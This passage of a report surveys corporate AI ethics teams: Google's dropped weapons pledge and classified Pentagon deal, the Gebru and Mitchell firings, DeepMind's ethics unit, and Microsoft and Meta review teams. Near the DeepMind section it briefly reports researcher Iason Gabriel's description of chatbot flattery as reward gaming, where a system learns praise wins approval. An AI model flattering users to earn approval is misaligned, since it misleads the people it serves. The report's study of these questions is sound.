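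This explanation is plausible. Most of the 2023 reviews were about putting generative AI into products, and a group that already fights abuse and misinformation has useful experience with that. Thirty people could hardly have kept up if the number of reviews had doubled again. But the old team's only job was to apply the principles, and its leader could argue for them with senior management. Inside trust and safety, that work would have to compete for attention with spam, fraud and other urgent problems. This report therefore classifies the team as absorbed. The number of reviewers may not have fallen, so any loss would have been in their authority, which is much harder to see from outside.

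### Google removes the list

On February 4, 2025, Google published new principles that omitted its earlier list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance. In the announcement, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and a second executive cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and called for companies and governments to work together on AI for national security. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the new principles still call for human oversight, testing, and respect for international law and human rights.

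Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, suspected another reason. In an interview that Turner quotes, he guessed that Google feared the Trump administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons, but he said he had no inside information.

Google's military business grew quickly after the change. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting." Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to teach seminars on using it responsibly.

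In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a chatbot service for unclassified work that ran on Google's Gemini models. It grew from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million a day six months later, according to Constantin (2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). Google was largely the sole provider of the service's main chatbot until August 2026, when the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

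### What Google can veto

On April 27, 2026, more than 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai in a letter to refuse all classified work. They argued that harmful uses on a secret network could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

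News of a classified agreement came out within a day. The tech publication The Information reported the terms. Reuters, which repeated them, could not verify the report at first, but a Google representative confirmed the agreement and a Pentagon official confirmed the central phrase about lawful use. The reported terms are:

- The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose."
- Both sides agree that the Pentagon "should not" use it for autonomous weapons, or for mass surveillance inside the United States, "without appropriate human oversight and control."
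- Google gets no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making."
- Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

Google therefore cannot veto a lawful use. Lawyers doubt that it could enforce the sentence on surveillance and weapons as a limit. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that OpenAI's Pentagon contract seemed to contain a guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance, and that Google's did not. He also thought that Google would have to remove any safeguard in the model that blocked something lawful the government wanted to do. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

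Nobody outside has the full text of both contracts, so these comparisons are provisional. The Intercept found that OpenAI's amended contract had a "System Oversight" section, which the government had blacked out completely, and that the Google documents had no such section. But the government had not yet released Google's classified agreement, so the section's absence from the released documents proves little.

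The word "lawful" also rules out less than it seems to. American agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and analyze it with AI, and legal experts told Nolan that this could amount to mass surveillance in practice. The contract also does not define "appropriate" human oversight.

Google would have trouble detecting a violation in any case, because classified networks have no connection to the public internet and the company can't see what users ask its models or what they do with the answers. Google told the Washington Examiner that offering access to its commercial models on standard terms was a responsible way to support national security, and gave logistics, translation and fleet maintenance as examples. The Pentagon may end up using Gemini mostly for tasks like these. A DeepMind researcher who opposed the agreement told Nolan that current language models are too large and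 slow to run inside a drone, but was mainly worried that the same terms would apply to later, more capable systems.

### The drone swarm contest

Google's withdrawal from a Pentagon drone contest is the best evidence that its ethics reviews still have some authority. It became public on the same day as the classified agreement. The contest offered $100 million in prizes for software that lets a commander steer a swarm of autonomous drones by voice, turning a spoken word such as "left" into digital instructions. Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but on February 11, 2026, a few weeks after submitting it, the company told the government that it was pulling out.

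Google's official reason for dropping the project was a lack of "resourcing," but Bloomberg saw internal records indicating that the decision followed an ethics review. If the review was the reason, reviewers stopped a project that Google had a good chance of winning money from, a year after the company deleted the weapons clause and two years after it broke up the Responsible Innovation team. Turner, who is otherwise scathing about Google's ethics promises, concedes that the review process seems to constrain the company "at least sometimes."

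The episode also counts against the charge of ethics washing. Google kept its withdrawal quiet and gave the government a more mundane explanation, whereas a company that wanted its ethics process to improve its image would have publicized the decision. Google may have wanted to avoid annoying a customer that was about to punish Anthropic for insisting on limits.

The case has limited significance. The prize money was small for Google, and the review came after Google had submitted a proposal, which suggests that nobody had to approve the bid beforehand. A single case is also not enough to establish how the reviewers treat other military work.

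Google's handling of the contest and the classified agreement is fairly consistent if the company still distinguishes custom tools from general-purpose ones. A narrow reading of the 2018 clause would have separated the two kinds of tool in roughly the same way, because software for commanding armed drones would be close to a weapon by design and a chatbot is not. But reviewers can only assess a purpose that somebody has declared. The contest rules described what the drone software was for, while under an agreement for any lawful purpose, Google may never learn that an officer has used Gemini to help select a target.

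### Abandoned or revised

Turner argues that Google abandoned its pledge. He thinks the point of a principle is to commit in advance, so that you can't talk yourself out of it later when the benefits look large. Google listed things it would not do, deleted the list when the commitment became inconvenient, and then signed a contract with no binding limit on those things.

Hassabis took a different view in an interview that Turner quotes. He said the world had become much more dangerous and Google needed to work with governments because nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. He also said the principles had not changed, since they had always been based on the requirement that benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

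A better defense of Google is that it had said its approach could change. In 2018 the company promised "a willingness to adapt" it, and the 2023 update stated above the list of exclusions that the list "may evolve." Google announced the revision publicly and gave reasons. By then there was a war in Europe, and AI had become much more capable. It is also reasonable to think that an elected government, rather than a company's executives, should decide which lawful military uses are acceptable. The Pentagon made much the same argument when it refused to let private companies have the final say over how it uses their products. And if companies could never revise their voluntary commitments, fewer would make them.

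This defense supports the decision to revise the principles, but not the claim that nothing changed. Only one of the four items in 2018 was a cost-benefit test. The weapons item made no exception for benefits, so an employee or customer could use it to tell what Google would refuse. This report classes the exclusions of weapons and surveillance as a pledge that Google reversed. The rest of the principles remain, and Google told the BBC in October 2026 that it still reviews public-sector contracts against them.

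Google was also less open about the agreement than it had been about the revision. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company never clearly told staff it was negotiating the agreement or had signed it. An internal memo about military partnerships didn't explicitly mention the agreement. This weakens Google's case, because a revision's legitimacy depends largely on openness.

Google's revision didn't cover a separate pledge that DeepMind had signed publicly in 2018, along with thousands of researchers, not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, also signed it. Turner thinks they should explain how the classified agreement is compatible with the pledge, say they no longer hold to it, or leave. The contract doesn't show that Gemini controls any weapon, so they may not have broken the pledge,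 but Google gave up the means of finding out.

### Why employees had less influence in 2026

The employees who objected in 2026 had the example of 2018 to follow, and got a very different result.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified use of Gemini, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value to Google | A few million dollars | Not public; the 2025 contract had a $200 million ceiling |
| Signatures | More than 4,000 | More than 600, later about 1,000 |
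| Resignations | Several to dozens | At least four by late October |
| Result | Google let the contract expire and published its principles | Google signed, and told staff it "proudly" works with the military |

Google's parent company had roughly twice as many employees in 2026 as in 2018, so the share who signed fell even more than the number of signers in the table. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Project Maven, told Fortune that fewer employees signed because layoffs had made workers more cautious and executives hoped that AI might replace some engineers. She said Google had also learned from 2018 and made it harder for employees to organize by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. According to The Next Web, a third of the signers of the April letter asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

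Google also had more to lose by refusing than in 2018. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon could easily have done without Gemini. Anthropic had held out for binding limits, and the government had just labeled it a risk to the military's supply chain. In 2018 the employees had asked Google to give up a small contract, and it faced no threat of punishment for doing so. Their success may therefore have made the employees look more powerful than they were.

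Turner assumed that Google had learned how to resist petitions, so he tried another approach. He judged that the company could withstand losing a hundred ordinary engineers but not a few stars, and he set out to win over Dean. About 250 colleagues signed a private letter asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed basic red lines. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms requiring human control over targeting and banning the use of AI to profile people who were not already under investigation. A panel of seven senior employees would advise on contracts, and Google would have to tell its AI staff each year if executives had overruled the panel.

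Hassabis asked Turner to have two senior policy employees evaluate the proposal. By Turner's account, they never did, and Google signed the contract. Turner acknowledges that readers can't verify what he writes about private conversations, and he doesn't know what Dean said to Pichai. He infers from the lack of binding limits in the contract that Dean never threatened to leave, but Dean could have made that threat and still failed to get those limits.

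The resignations continued for months. Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, reported in June that a Google director was leaving over the agreement. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October. According to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, and she stopped working the day after the agreement became public, using sick leave and holiday. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, also resigned that month and told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for classified military work.

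The protests did have some effect on the Pentagon. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google. They feared it might back out again, because it had dropped Project Maven eight years earlier and because Dean and other Google researchers had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The agreement came about six weeks later.

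## Ethics research teams at Google and DeepMind

Outsiders rarely learned what Google's product reviewers had decided, but two other teams were supposed to publish their work. Google's Ethical AI team and DeepMind Ethics & Society both started in late 2017 and employed researchers to study the harms of AI, including AI that their own company was building. Within about three years, Google's team had lost both its leaders after a dispute over a paper. DeepMind quietly stopped using the Ethics & Society name but still publishes the same kind of research.

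### What the Ethical AI team did

Margaret Mitchell joined Google from Microsoft in 2016 and formed its ethics research team a year later. Timnit Gebru, one of the two researchers behind *Gender Shades*, became co-leader in September 2018. The team had about a dozen members, including sociologists and anthropologists, and belonged to Google Brain, the company's most prominent AI lab at the time. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a long Wired article, is the fullest account of the team.

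The team's main job was research, but Mitchell also wanted to change products. Her colleagues noticed that Gmail's Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails, defaulted to "he" for an engineer. One of them quietly raised this with an engineer on the project, and Google eventually stopped the feature from using gendered pronouns. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face recognition service to identifying public figures, and to offer it only to media companies it had vetted. Google probably lost some sales as a result, because Microsoft and Amazon were selling general-purpose services at the time.

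The team's best-known product was the Model Card, a short document that describes where an AI model works well and where it is likely to fail. A card for a face detector, for example, might show how accurate the detector is on different kinds of pictures. The team introduced Model Cards in January 2019, and Google's cloud division adopted the idea.

All of this depended on persuasion, because the team had no power to stop a launch. Mitchell sometimes wrote the code for a safeguard herself when nobody would assign an engineer to it.

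### The paper on large language models

In September 2020 about 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Nobody had invited the Ethical AI team. That month Gebru began a paper on the subject with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Mitchell, three other members of the team and one of Bender's students joined them.

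*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* reviewed existing research and reported no new experiments. It discussed the energy needed to train language models and the difficulty of finding biased or abusive text in huge collections of web pages. The title compares a language model to a parrot that repeats offensive words without knowing what they mean. According to VentureBeat, which obtained a draft, the paper also examined who benefits from the models, who is harmed, and whether a model can be too big. Google had a commercial interest in these questions because it had added its own language model, BERT, to its search engine a year earlier.

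In November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru's manager then read her a list of objections from a document he was not allowed to send her. According to the document, the paper was too bleak, and Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems. Gebru was not told who had written the document.

Gebru and Google disagree about whether she followed the company's rules. Platformer published their emails in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's research division, wrote that the team had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for a review. He also objected that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had told the public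 relations and policy staff about the paper before she started writing it, and that in two months they had only asked her for updates. She also said she had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment.

Both accounts could be accurate, since someone can tell colleagues about a draft and still submit it late for review. But a late submission doesn't explain why Google wanted the paper withdrawn rather than corrected. Missing citations are easy to add, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

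Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she would leave once she had prepared her team. The same day, she wrote to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, telling them to stop writing documents about diversity because it made no difference. The next day, Kacholia rejected the offer and, partly because of that message, ended Gebru's employment sooner than Gebru had proposed.

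Google has always said that Gebru resigned, and Gebru says that Google fired her. Google's version has some basis, because she set conditions for staying. But she had not agreed to leave that week, and Google chose the date, so "fired" is the better description.

MIT Technology Review (2020) counted more than 1,400 Google employees among those protesting Gebru's treatment. She blamed racism, sexism and censorship. Simonite could not establish who had decided to block the paper, and he reports other possible reasons. Some colleagues found Gebru confrontational, and others suspected that rival teams working on responsible AI thought she was intruding on their territory. Google said its managers had withheld details of the feedback because they feared she would circulate it.

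### Mitchell's firing

Mitchell then used a script to search her work email for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google locked her out of its network in January 2021 and fired her on February 19. In a statement to Axios, the company accused her of several violations of its conduct and security rules, including taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Simonite's sources said the script was retrieving notes she had kept about incidents she considered discriminatory. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. The Alphabet Workers Union, to which she belonged, had already said it was worried about retaliation, according to *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021).

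Nobody disputes that Mitchell ran the search, but people disagree about what she took and why Google punished her for it. Outsiders can't settle those questions without seeing the files. Her case is weaker evidence than Gebru's about control of research, because Google's stated reason had nothing to do with a paper.

On the day it fired Mitchell, Google told staff that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit, but it did not release the findings. Dean apologized for how he had handled the matter, NDTV reported, and Google said it would begin grading executives on workforce diversity.

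### The promise to double the staff

A day earlier, Google had put the Ethical AI team and several groups working on fairness under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering who would report to Dean. Kacholia no longer supervised them. Croak said she wanted researchers to discuss their disagreements "in a more diplomatic way," according to Fortune. Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru and Mitchell, left for Apple.

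In May 2021 Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 and increase their funding. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) reports that Google declined to give a timeline or any staffing or funding figures, and that Croak said only that the teams were still growing. Alex Hanna, who had left the Ethical AI team in February 2022 for a research institute founded by Gebru, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened."

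Hanna may not have known the headcount of the whole division, and Google had set no deadline, so a year was perhaps too early to call the promise broken. The promise was also nearly impossible to check, because the new division combined five or six teams and the accessibility team had moved out of it. Earlier in 2021 Google had claimed that hundreds of people worked on responsible AI, so it must have been counting a larger group than the one it planned to expand to 200.

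Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the division, told Tech Brew that product teams had no obligation to get an ethics review from it. More staff would not have changed that. YouTube and Safe Search did ask for the division's advice, but Lemoine considered them exceptions. He still thought Google was "heading in the right direction."

The division did produce useful work. In *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Çakmakli, 2024), one of its teams describes helping the sociologist Ellis Monk release a scale of skin tones for testing whether image software works equally well for everyone. Google uses the scale in Search and Photos. To improve speech recognition, the team also worked with Howard University on a collection of African American speech, which the university owns. These projects addressed failures, including those *Gender Shades* had exposed. They also improved Google's products, so managers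 had little reason to object to them.

### Two more moves

When Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind in April 2023, the responsible AI teams stayed in Google Research, according to Fortune (2023). They joined the merged lab, Google DeepMind, in an April 2024 reorganization. Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* notes that this followed a scandal over Gemini, which had generated historically inaccurate pictures of people. Researchers who work closely with developers have a better chance of catching such a failure before release, but they also answer to managers who are under pressure to release.

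In the memo announcing the move, Pichai told employees that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics."

In August 2026 Google announced that in early September it would move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Global affairs runs the company's lobbying and public policy. The team tests whether Google's models could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Staff warned managers that the team would lose independence and see less of the Gemini developers' work, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

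Those objections are hard to dismiss, because Google justified the 2024 move by arguing that such teams should be near the developers. It isn't clear how many of the 90 people came from the groups Croak had led. This report classes the Ethical AI team as absorbed.

### DeepMind Ethics & Society

DeepMind launched its ethics research unit on October 3, 2017, after 18 months of preparation, according to AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017). *Deepmind ai ethics society research group* (2017), a copy of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev, reports that the unit started with eight full-time staff and that its six outside fellows, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, were unpaid.

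In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, the unit's leaders, Legassick and Harding (2017), said they hoped to challenge assumptions, including DeepMind's own. TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017) described the launch as a way to repair DeepMind's image after Britain's information commissioner ruled that a trial using patient data had broken privacy law. The unit also promised to be open about its research and funding.

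DeepMind's ethics unit spent some of its early effort funding outside work on the subject. DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world* lists unrestricted grants to several universities, along with public discussions and citizens' juries with the Royal Society and the RSA, two British learned organizations. DeepMind had planned for the unit to have about 25 staff within a year, but it is unclear whether it ever reached that number.

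It is also unclear how Ethics & Society ended. *Verity Harding*, an undated biography from Jesus College, Cambridge, describes Harding, one of the unit's two leaders, as the former head of DeepMind's "Policy and Partnerships team." It says she founded that team to explore the real-world impacts of AI, which is almost exactly how she had described Ethics & Society in 2017. DeepMind therefore seems to have renamed the unit or merged it into a policy team. The biography places Harding on secondment in Cambridge. It is unclear when the change happened, where most of the other staff went, or whether DeepMind announced it.

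The research itself continued. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher, joined DeepMind in the year of the launch and was still there in July 2026, according to *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. In 2020 he argued that alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the right goals, is partly political, because somebody has to choose whose values the system follows. In 2021 his team warned that language models could spread bias and false information, use a lot of energy, infringe copyright, and lead people to trust them as if they were human.

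Gabriel later described flattery by chatbots as a kind of cheating, in which a system rewarded for approval learns that praise is the easiest way to get it. Huxiu reports that this influenced how Google trains Gemini. DeepMind also uses his team's framework for judging AI agents, which weighs the interests of the user, the developer, society and the AI system itself. He now leads research on how much more capable AI could change the economy and politics. Ethics & Society probably counts as absorbed, since research on its subject has outlasted its name.

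### Which critical papers got through

Both teams had the same built-in conflict. Research on a company's harms is most valuable when it reports something the company doesn't want to hear, but the company decides whether its employees may publish it. Simonite compares the teams' researchers to scientists who study pollution while working for a mining or chemical company, and whose findings are treated with suspicion by independent experts.

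Employees of these companies published many critical papers, so the companies did not simply suppress criticism. Dean wrote that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her Google co-authors, and the team attacked the industry's obsession with scale in some of its papers. In the cases below, the companies' responses ranged from easily approving a paper to ordering its withdrawal.

| Work | Subject | What the employer did |
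| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's first paper on fairness, 2016 | Unequal treatment by predictive software | Delayed it for months, then publicized it |
| Mitchell's first paper at Google | Smile detection across races and genders | Held several meetings with lawyers over the wording |
| *Gender Shades*, 2018, while Gebru worked at Microsoft | Errors in face analysis by Microsoft and others | Promoted a newspaper article about it |
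| Study of recommendation software, 2020 | Systems that choose what users see | Told the researchers to "strike a positive tone" |
| *Stochastic Parrots*, 2020 | Large language models | Ordered them to withdraw it or remove Google's names |
| Paper by Nicholas Carlini and others, after Gebru left | Large language models | Had lawyers play down the problems, according to Carlini |
| Warnings by Gabriel's team, 2021 | Large language models | Let them publish, with no known dispute |

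Google tightened its rules for researchers in 2020. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) revealed a new review for "sensitive topics," which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis or race. In at least three cases, Google asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light. The list of topics also included bias in Google's own services, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). A manager who asked for a positive tone added that this didn't mean hiding from "the real challenges."

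One Google employee told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising, the company's main businesses. The table mostly fits that explanation, but Gabriel's team made several of the same criticisms only a year after *Stochastic Parrots*. DeepMind had less money at stake in language models at the time, and Google had just learned how much damage suppressing a paper could do. Gebru's conflicts with her managers over diversity may have mattered as much as the paper, and two cases aren't enough to separate these explanations.

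Microsoft probably tolerated *Gender Shades* partly because it kept its research division fairly separate from its products to give researchers freedom. This suggests that distance from products lets a team publish more freely but also makes it easier to ignore. A team close to the developers can fix a product, as Mitchell's did with Smart Reply, but its findings are more likely to threaten a launch.

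The table also leaves out any papers that researchers decided not to write. Mitchell chose to study smiles partly because people have pleasant associations with them, and she still had to attend those meetings with lawyers. Other researchers may have learned from this and picked safer topics. In November 2026, DeepMind employees in London were complaining about legally binding limits on what they could say publicly, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026).

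Company researchers could partly fix the problem with little effort by disclosing who had vetted their work and how. Several founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed this in April 2021, and Gebru had asked for something similar before she lost her job. A year after the proposal, Google would not tell Tech Brew whether it had changed its review process, and Hanna said that what happened to a paper still depended on which reviewer it got.

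## Product ethics teams at Microsoft, Meta and Twitter

Google and DeepMind employed ethics researchers mainly to publish. Microsoft, Meta (called Facebook until October 2021) and Twitter also had ethics teams that worked on the companies' own products. Between September 2022 and November 2023, the three companies broke up or fired four such teams. Microsoft and Meta said the work would continue elsewhere in the company, closer to particular products or problems. Microsoft also kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes rules that product teams have to follow, so its case allows a comparison between a team that gave advice and an office that has formal power.

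| Team | Staff | Role | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft: Ethics and Society | About 30 in 2020, about 7 from October 2022 | Help designers apply the AI principles | Absorbed; last members laid off in March 2023 |
| Microsoft: Office of Responsible AI | No separate figure; 400 people across the company in 2023 | Write binding rules and review sensitive uses | Continues |
| Meta: Responsible Innovation | About two dozen | Advise product teams on possible harms | Absorbed in September 2022 |
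| Meta: Responsible AI | 30 in 2020, later nearly 40, then about 25 | Study bias, document algorithms, help with compliance | Absorbed in November 2023 |
| Twitter: machine learning ethics | Unclear | Audit Twitter's algorithms and publish the results | Closed in November 2022 |

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft adopted six AI principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. These are too general to tell a designer what to do, and a former member of the Ethics and Society team told Platformer that people would look at them and say they didn't know how they applied. The team's job was to show them how, and "to create rules in areas where there were none." It also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help designers imagine how a product might hurt someone.

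Microsoft's product ethics team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganization in October 2022 left about seven, and most of the others moved to different jobs at Microsoft. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the decision in a meeting, according to audio obtained by Platformer. He said that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed." He refused an employee's request to reconsider, but said the team was "evolving" rather than going away, because more of its work would happen inside product teams. On March 6, 2023, Microsoft told the remaining members in a video call that it was eliminating the team.

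Montgomery gave two compatible reasons in the same meeting. Only the first, the wish to ship faster, explains why Microsoft acted in October 2022, and it is no reason to expect better ethics work.

The team's best-documented warning concerned Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written descriptions. Testers found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works." In a 2022 memo, the team proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for their name. Employees said Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, but didn't say what it had changed.

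The memo's main argument was that complaints from artists would damage Microsoft's brand. The team had no power to stop a launch, so it had good reason to present an ethical problem as a risk to the brand.

### The office that writes the rules

Microsoft's more formal system began in 2017 with Aether, an advisory committee of researchers, engineers and lawyers. Eric Horvitz, who also chaired the Partnership on AI, led it. In an April 2018 talk, he said that Microsoft had given up significant sales on the committee's advice and had limited how some other customers could use its technology. He didn't name the customers. Aether still exists, and Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* lists it among the groups that help find and reduce AI risks.

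Aether could only advise, but the Office of Responsible AI, founded in 2019, sets company policy through an internal rulebook called the Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft wrote the first version that year and published a revised version in 2022. The Standard turns each principle into steps that a team must complete. Under fairness, for example, a team building speech recognition must identify groups of people for whom the software might work less well, then test whether it does.

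When Microsoft published the 2022 version of the Standard, it announced that it would retire features of its face analysis service that were supposed to infer people's emotions, age and gender. This is the clearest public case of Microsoft taking something off the market because of the Standard, and customers were already using the service.

Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard again, with contributions from more than 80 employees on over 30 teams, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Some requirements now apply to every model, platform or application, and others apply only in particular situations. One new policy covers chatbots that remember users and hold personal conversations. It requires techniques to keep the chatbots from acting like humans and sets boundaries to help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people.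 For the first time, the Standard also covers AI applications that Microsoft gets from other companies.

Before release, a team with a generative AI product answers a short set of factual questions. Software uses the answers to assign the requirements that fit the product's risk, and experts give guidance. A product also needs a "Sensitive Uses" review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

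- Seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, for example by deciding who gets health care first.
- Cause significant physical or psychological injury.
- Restrict people's human rights, as cameras with AI in public places could restrict the right to assemble.

The reviewers can impose requirements that go beyond the Standard. The office also keeps a list of restricted uses and sets specific limits on them, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* filing with the OECD. Microsoft can't deploy another company's AI application for a restricted use.

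Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, lead a council of corporate vice presidents that sits above the office. Montgomery had told the Ethics and Society team that Scott was one of the two executives demanding speed. Scott has the power to make a reluctant division follow the rules he helps oversee, but he is also responsible for getting the technology out.

### What Microsoft's case numbers show

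The office's workload has grown quickly. Product teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for expert guidance in 2024 and nearly 2,500 between July 2025 and June 2026. There were also more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases in the second period, almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 since 2019. More than 30% of them involved AI agents or similar systems that act on a user's behalf, and nearly 30% were products made for particular customers.

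The latest public figure for Microsoft's responsible AI staff appears to date from 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported that the number of people working on responsible AI across the company had risen from 350 to 400 in 2023, a total that included existing employees with new duties. A little more than half worked on it full-time. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, guessed in *Who’s Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) that this was equivalent to about 300 full-time jobs, or at most 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce. Without a newer figure, outsiders can't tell whether the number of reviewers has kept up with a caseload that has almost doubled since 2024.

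Microsoft's published cases do show reviewers and developers changing products:

- For Copilot Voice, a talking version of Microsoft's chatbot, the developers added a check that blocks speech straying too far from the voices a user can choose. This was meant to stop the system from imitating a real person.
- Smart Impression drafts the summary of a radiologist's report. Reviewers issued requirements for it, and the developers left it off by default and made it impossible to file a draft without a radiologist's approval.
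- Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, has to ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission.

These are sensible safeguards, and the developers of Smart Impression also tested it on 40,000 reports with more than 100 radiologists before releasing it more widely. But all three products launched. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that the company says it has declined to build or deploy some AI applications. However, Microsoft doesn't say how many launches reviewers refused or delayed in the 2026 report's chapter on release decisions.

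The office has more formal authority than Ethics and Society had, because teams must submit their products to it and meet its requirements. As with Google's reviewers, it is hard to judge how often the office uses that authority against a product that executives badly want.

### Meta's two teams

Margaret Stewart, a vice president at Facebook, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018. It included engineers, ethicists and people with a background in civil rights. The team had an advisory role and consulted users, academics and outside privacy specialists about planned features. In the example reported by the press, it recommended that Facebook Dating not let users filter potential partners by race (PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking are we the baddies*).

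Meta disbanded the team in September 2022, a year after Stewart wrote that she was optimistic about its work. The company said it remained committed to the team's goals but could use its resources better on issue-specific teams, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta Dissolves its “Responsible Innovation Team”* (2022). It expected most members to do similar work elsewhere but did not guarantee them jobs.

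Money was probably part of the reason Meta axed the team. The company had just reported its first fall in revenue as a public company, and its share price had more than halved since January (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). Zvika Krieger, who had led the team until earlier that year, blamed the economy. When budgets tighten, he said, there is "a higher bar in terms of how much impact" such teams have. He noted that Meta still had thousands of people working on privacy, hate speech and misinformation (Vanham, Meyer and Murray, 2022, *After Facebook and Twitter layoffs, dozens of companies, including Warby Parker*).

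Krieger's point supports Meta's explanation, because a company with thousands of specialists could lose two dozen generalists without giving up on safety. But specialists work on harms the company already recognizes. A general team exists to ask questions that don't fall under privacy, hate speech or misinformation, such as whether a dating app should have a race filter.

Facebook's Responsible AI team had a different origin. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the company's chief technology officer asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to examine how its algorithms affected society. Quiñonero Candela had built many of those algorithms and later announced the company's grant to Munich. According to *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021), his group merged with a privacy team in 2020 to form Responsible AI. Other accounts date the team to 2019.

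Hao wanted to know what the team was doing about lies and hate speech, but Facebook kept steering the interviews back to bias, such as an advertising system that shows certain jobs to white people and not to minorities. She concluded that the team concentrated on bias because this helped the company avoid regulation that could slow its growth. Work on misinformation threatened growth directly. Facebook's engineers tested each new model for ranking posts on a small share of users and discarded it if likes, shares and comments fell too far. Posts that made people angry tended to do well in this test. A team that wanted to demote them would have had to argue against the main measure by which Facebook judged its engineers' work.

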